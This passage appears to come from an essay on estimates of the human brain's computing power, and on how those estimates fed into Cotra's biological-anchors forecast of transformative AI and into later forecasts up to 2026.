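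Other considerations lower the estimate. Many of a network's multiplications involve a zero, and the chip maker Cerebras estimates that 50–98% of multiplications on ordinary hardware are wasted this way. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates leave out such operations, so leaving them out for the network too would reduce its operation count. Engineers can also shrink many trained networks with little loss of accuracy, although EfficientNet-B2 is already efficient.

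Another objection is that the effort a brain puts into a task is a poor guide to how much computation the task needs. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes a lot of neural activity, but a computer can do it in a single FLOP. Carlsmith replies that evolution never optimised the brain for arithmetic, whereas animals have always had to recognise food and predators. This makes vision a fairer test than most tasks, but the brain may still use far more computation than vision requires.

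### Estimates from the retina, speech and translation

Carlsmith also applied the functional method to the retina, the thin layer of neurons in the eye, which scientists understand much better. The roboticist Hans Moravec had assumed that each of the retina's million output cells signals edges or motion ten times a second and that each signal takes 100 calculations, for a total of 1e9 calculations a second. The brain is 1e3 to 1e6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses neurons, synapses, weight or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 1e12 to 1e15 calculations a second.

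The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Estimates based on networks trained to reproduce the spikes of retinal cells are 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina and 1e16 to 1e20 for the brain. Here the FLOP count does depend on neural prediction, because the networks were built for that purpose. Carlsmith suspects that these networks are larger than they need to be. One would take about 2e10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels, twice what EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify ten much larger colour pictures a second.

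Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, made similar estimates from language in 2019. The speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 runs on about 1e9 FLOP/s, and Drexler supposed that speech recognition occupies at least 0.1% of the brain, which implies about 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Google's translation system needs 1e11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence a second. If that corresponds to 1% of the brain's activity, the total is 1e13 FLOP/s. Both figures are far below Carlsmith's middle estimate, which includes a factor of 100 for reaching human level that Drexler did not apply. Without that factor, Carlsmith's middle estimate would fall to 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s.

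A blog post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, compares V1 with CoAtNet-7, a classifier that uses 2.6e12 FLOP per image. At ten images a second, and with V1 holding 0.3% of the brain's neurons, this scales to about 9e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The result falls within Carlsmith's middle range, but the agreement means little because CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2, and the calculation treats it as doing everything V1 does, an assumption the post later rejects.

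### Carlsmith's conclusions

Taking all four methods together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more than 1e21. At the time, a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could do 1e14 FLOP/s. He warned that even with enough hardware to run a system that matches the brain, people might not know how to create the software or have the resources to train it.

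The visual cortex played a small part in these conclusions, since Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one and used it mainly to ask whether 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of the mechanistic range, might be far too low. Getting well above that figure requires assuming both that EfficientNet-B2 covers no more than about 1% of V1's work and that doing that 1% properly would take over a thousand times the network's computation. Carlsmith didn't rule this out, but he took the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that the range of 1e13 to 1e17 isn't much too low. The retina networks gave higher figures, which he considered even weaker evidence that the range is much too low.

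## What did forecasts of advanced AI take from these estimates?

The best-known forecast to use Carlsmith's work is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, wanted to predict when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra compared it with six quantities from biology, five of which depend on how much computation the human brain performs.

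### From the brain to a date

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s. She supposes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 1e16 FLOP/s, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, compared other technologies with their natural counterparts and found that they tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

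Cotra then estimates the model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thinks 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough, since people read about four words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. She settles on roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives a model of about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

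Bigger models need more training data. Cotra combines the quantities in one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the compute needed to run the model, in FLOP/s, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples, where K is a constant estimated from existing networks. H, the effective horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

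One model she considers could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes it runs at 1e11 FLOP/s and has 3e9 parameters and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700, it needs about 6.5e10 training examples. Multiplying the FLOP/s, the horizon in seconds and the number of examples gives about 2e25 FLOP. She put the cost of training at $200 million in 2020 and thought this might explain why nobody had trained such a model.

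The horizon is the input she was least sure of. Predicting the next word in a sentence gives feedback almost at once, but it might take months to tell whether a model has become better at learning new skills. Cotra split the possibilities into three ranges, which account for three of her six anchors:

| Anchor | Basis | Weight | Median training FLOP | Effect of a tenfold higher brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
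| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 1e28 | 10 times more |
| Short horizon | Network scaled to the brain, seconds to minutes per example | 20% | 1e31 | About 60 times more |
| Genome | Brain's running cost, but one parameter per byte of the genome | 10% | 3e33 | 10 times more |
| Medium horizon | Network scaled to the brain, minutes to days per example | 30% | 3e34 | About 60 times more |
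| Long horizon | Network scaled to the brain, weeks to decades per example | 15% | 1e38 | About 60 times more |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 1e41 | None directly |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, so that anchor doesn't depend on an estimate for the human brain. If 1e21 such animals were alive at any time, each performing 1e4 FLOP/s, together they would perform 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds.

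The framework uses three more assumptions to turn these totals into dates, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing. It assumes that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The result was an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

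### How much depended on the visual cortex?

When deriving the training requirements, Cotra cites Carlsmith for the number of synapses and how often they receive signals. She doesn't cite him on vision or compare networks with neurons there. She sets image-processing networks aside when estimating the ratio of FLOP to parameters, because they perform unusually many operations per parameter and she thinks a transformative model would look more like a language model.

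Object recognition does come up as a reason to think that the evolution anchor overestimates the computation needed. Networks had learned to recognise objects with far less computation than evolution took to produce animals that could. This argument depends only on performance, so it would be just as strong if the networks' activity looked nothing like the cortex's.

The visual cortex could also have influenced the forecast through the brain estimate, which the blogger Scott Alexander's explainer *Biological Anchors* traces to Carlsmith's report. But vision was only a check on Carlsmith's range, so without that check Cotra would probably have had much the same central figure and somewhat less reason to trust it.

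### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor has the simplest arithmetic. Thirty-two years is about 1e9 seconds, so the computation in a human upbringing is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by 1e9. The table does this for the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range:

| Brain FLOP/s | Total by age 32 | When the largest training runs passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 FLOP | By 2019 (AlphaStar, about 1e23) |
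| 1e15 | 1e24 FLOP | By 2022 (PaLM, about 2.5e24) |
| 1e17 | 1e26 FLOP | Around 2025 (extrapolated) |

AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft, and PaLM is a Google language model. The last entry uses Epoch's estimate that the computation available for a leading training run grows 3.6-fold a year, which is cited in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the forecast. Four years of growth at that rate from PaLM's training computation gives about 4e26 FLOP for 2026. The true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower, but it is probably above 1e26.

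Training runs have therefore used more computation than a human brain does while growing up, on every estimate in the range. If matching that total were enough, and the brain ran at 1e15 FLOP/s, someone could have trained a transformative model in 2022. Cotra expected that it would not be enough, because training a network takes far more experience than teaching a person. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on as much text as a person would read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a head start, such as a rough idea of what faces look like.

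She therefore raised the median to 1,000 times the brain's total, or 1e27 FLOP. She then reasoned that if amounts of computation close to AlphaStar's were enough, some company would already have made a fortune that way. She ruled those amounts out, which moved the median to 1e28, about 25 times the extrapolated size of a 2026 run.

### What an error in the brain estimate does to the date

Under the lifetime anchor, a tenfold error in the brain estimate produces a tenfold error in the estimate of training computation. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes 1.8 years (log 10 ÷ log 3.6) to make up that difference.

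The three horizon anchors are more sensitive to the brain estimate because it affects both the computation per training example and the number of examples. A model that takes ten times as much computation to run also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many examples, and its training computation rises 63-fold.

| Assumed growth | Yearly multiple | Delay, lifetime anchor | Delay, horizon anchors |
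|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions after 2025 | 2.5 | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Computation alone, recent rate | 3.6 | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Computation and better algorithms, recent rate | 10.7 | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

An error of this size is easy to make in the visual cortex estimate, so even if the forecast had used that estimate directly, the error would move the date by a few years at most. But going from the bottom to the top of the mechanistic range, from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, adds about 13 years to the horizon anchors at 3.6-fold growth, and about 18 years at Cotra's slower rate. The choice of horizon matters about as much, since the short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of ten million.

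### Cannell's argument from vision

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, gave vision a much larger role in a 2022 forecast. He proposed that the ability of a well-designed network, biological or artificial, depends mainly on the total computation used to train it. To support this, he ranked brains, parts of brains and AI systems by ability and compared the total computation used to train each.

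Vision provides the closest match. Cannell estimated that an owl monkey's visual cortex performs about 1e21 operations by the time the animal matures. The monkey has about 1% of the human brain's capacity and matures ten times faster than a human, and Cannell assumed that the visual cortex makes up a tenth of its brain. Training the large vision model in OpenAI's CLIP system, which learned from 400 million captioned images, also took about 1e21 operations. Cannell ranked the model's ability between that of the owl monkey's visual cortex and that of the human one. He added that networks had for years been able to predict activity in IT, and took this as a sign that they compute the same things as the brain.

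He estimated that the whole human brain has performed 1e25 operations by about age 30. Leading training runs were approaching that total, so he gave a 75% chance of human-level general AI by 2032. He also argued against Cotra that her formula, applied to a visual cortex, would have put primate-level vision far in the future, even though it had more or less arrived.

That criticism has some merit. Cannell's figure implies that the brain runs at 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's central estimate, yet his forecast is about twenty years earlier. It is earlier because his training estimate includes neither long horizons nor a thousandfold penalty for inefficient learning. If vision networks learned their task on roughly the same budget as a monkey, that is reason to doubt such large penalties, at least for perception.

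How good the match is depends on what counts as vision. Cannell estimated that classification was only about 10% of the visual neurons' work, and assumed that progress on the rest would follow. One reader objected that image recognisers do not predict what should happen next in a scene. Others doubted his comparisons with whole animals, because a cat can learn tricks from a trainer, unlike the game-playing network he ranked beside it. Another pointed out that PaLM had used more computation than his total for the brain's language areas but still seemed well below human level. Cannell replied that PaLM was comparable to those areas alone, not to a whole person.

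The evidence from neural recordings is also weaker than he supposed, because very different networks predict IT about equally well. And the agreement at 1e21 depends on which network represents artificial vision. ResNet-152 took about a hundredth of CLIP's computation to train, so a comparison based on it would make the monkey look inefficient.

Cannell's date looks better in 2026 than Cotra's does, but this is little evidence about vision, because the date comes from the growth of training runs towards 1e25. By extrapolation from PaLM, they passed that level around 2023. Cannell had said that computation on this scale would make human-level AI possible but not certain, so the lack of such a system since then doesn't refute him.

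### How Cotra's forecast fared

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, saw better prospects for training on short horizons, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

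By 2026, even 2040 was towards the late end of the usual range of forecasts. Alexander asks in his retrospective how Cotra's framework could get so much right and still miss by about twenty years. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were close. Her largest error was to expect algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch puts the figure at 200%. She also didn't account for training runs getting longer, which was a smaller error.

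That estimate came from image classifiers, so vision networks affected the forecast as a measure of how fast software improves. A 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown found that EfficientNet-B0, a smaller relative of the network in Carlsmith's calculation, could match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with 44 times less training computation. The computation required had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by about 68% a year. Cotra, who wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", then assumed a slower rate for transformative AI. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while progress on harder tasks was much faster.

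The medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP is 3e11 times what GPT-3 used in 2020. Alexander puts the growth Cotra expected, in computation and algorithms combined, at 3.6-fold a year. Calculated roughly, that rate would close the gap around 2041, while the measured rate of 10.7-fold would close it around 2031. (Cotra's own median was later because she expected growth to slow.) The ten-year difference is several times the effect of a tenfold error in the brain estimate. In a fuller test, John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got a forecast of 2030.

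Alexander does not fault the brain estimate. He thinks the three horizon lengths were each wrong by at least a factor of ten, though the errors largely cancel, and he reports that keeping only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This does not confirm the figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, because nobody will know how much computation a transformative model needs until someone trains one, and an overly long horizon could offset a brain estimate that was too low.

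Some later forecasters no longer use estimates of the brain's computing power at all. The forecast revised in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) originally set the computation needed for an AI that could replace human programmers by extrapolating from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This extrapolation is uncertain, as the brain estimates are, but forecasters can test it against new models every few months.

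### The running cost of a 2026 model

Language models also allow a check on the brain estimate that doesn't involve training. In a simple network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so producing a token (a word or part of a word) requires about 2 FLOP per parameter. Many large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only those active parameters.

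If a capable model of this kind has 50 billion active parameters, it uses 1e11 FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, it uses 1e12 FLOP/s, a tenth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range and a thousandth of his central figure. Even a model with a trillion active parameters would use 2e13 FLOP/s at the same speed, just above the bottom of the range.

If such a model writes a program as well as a professional does, then 1e12 FLOP/s is enough for that task at that speed. Carlsmith was looking for this kind of evidence, since he was asking how much computing power would be sufficient. It counts against the idea that skilled mental work in general needs 1e17 FLOP/s.

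It is much weaker evidence about the whole brain. The model doesn't control a body or keep learning from each day's work as a person does, and its training on far more text than anyone could read may reduce the computation it needs later. Its computing rate also depends on the speed chosen for it. At 100 tokens a second the same model uses 1e13 FLOP/s, and it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

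Scaling up from language to the whole brain raises the same problem Carlsmith had with vision, because the estimate depends on what fraction of the brain's work the model does. If the model does a tenth of it, the whole brain comes to 1e13 FLOP/s, and if it does a thousandth, 1e15. The compute needed to run the model is easy to calculate, but no measurement of the model shows which fraction is right.
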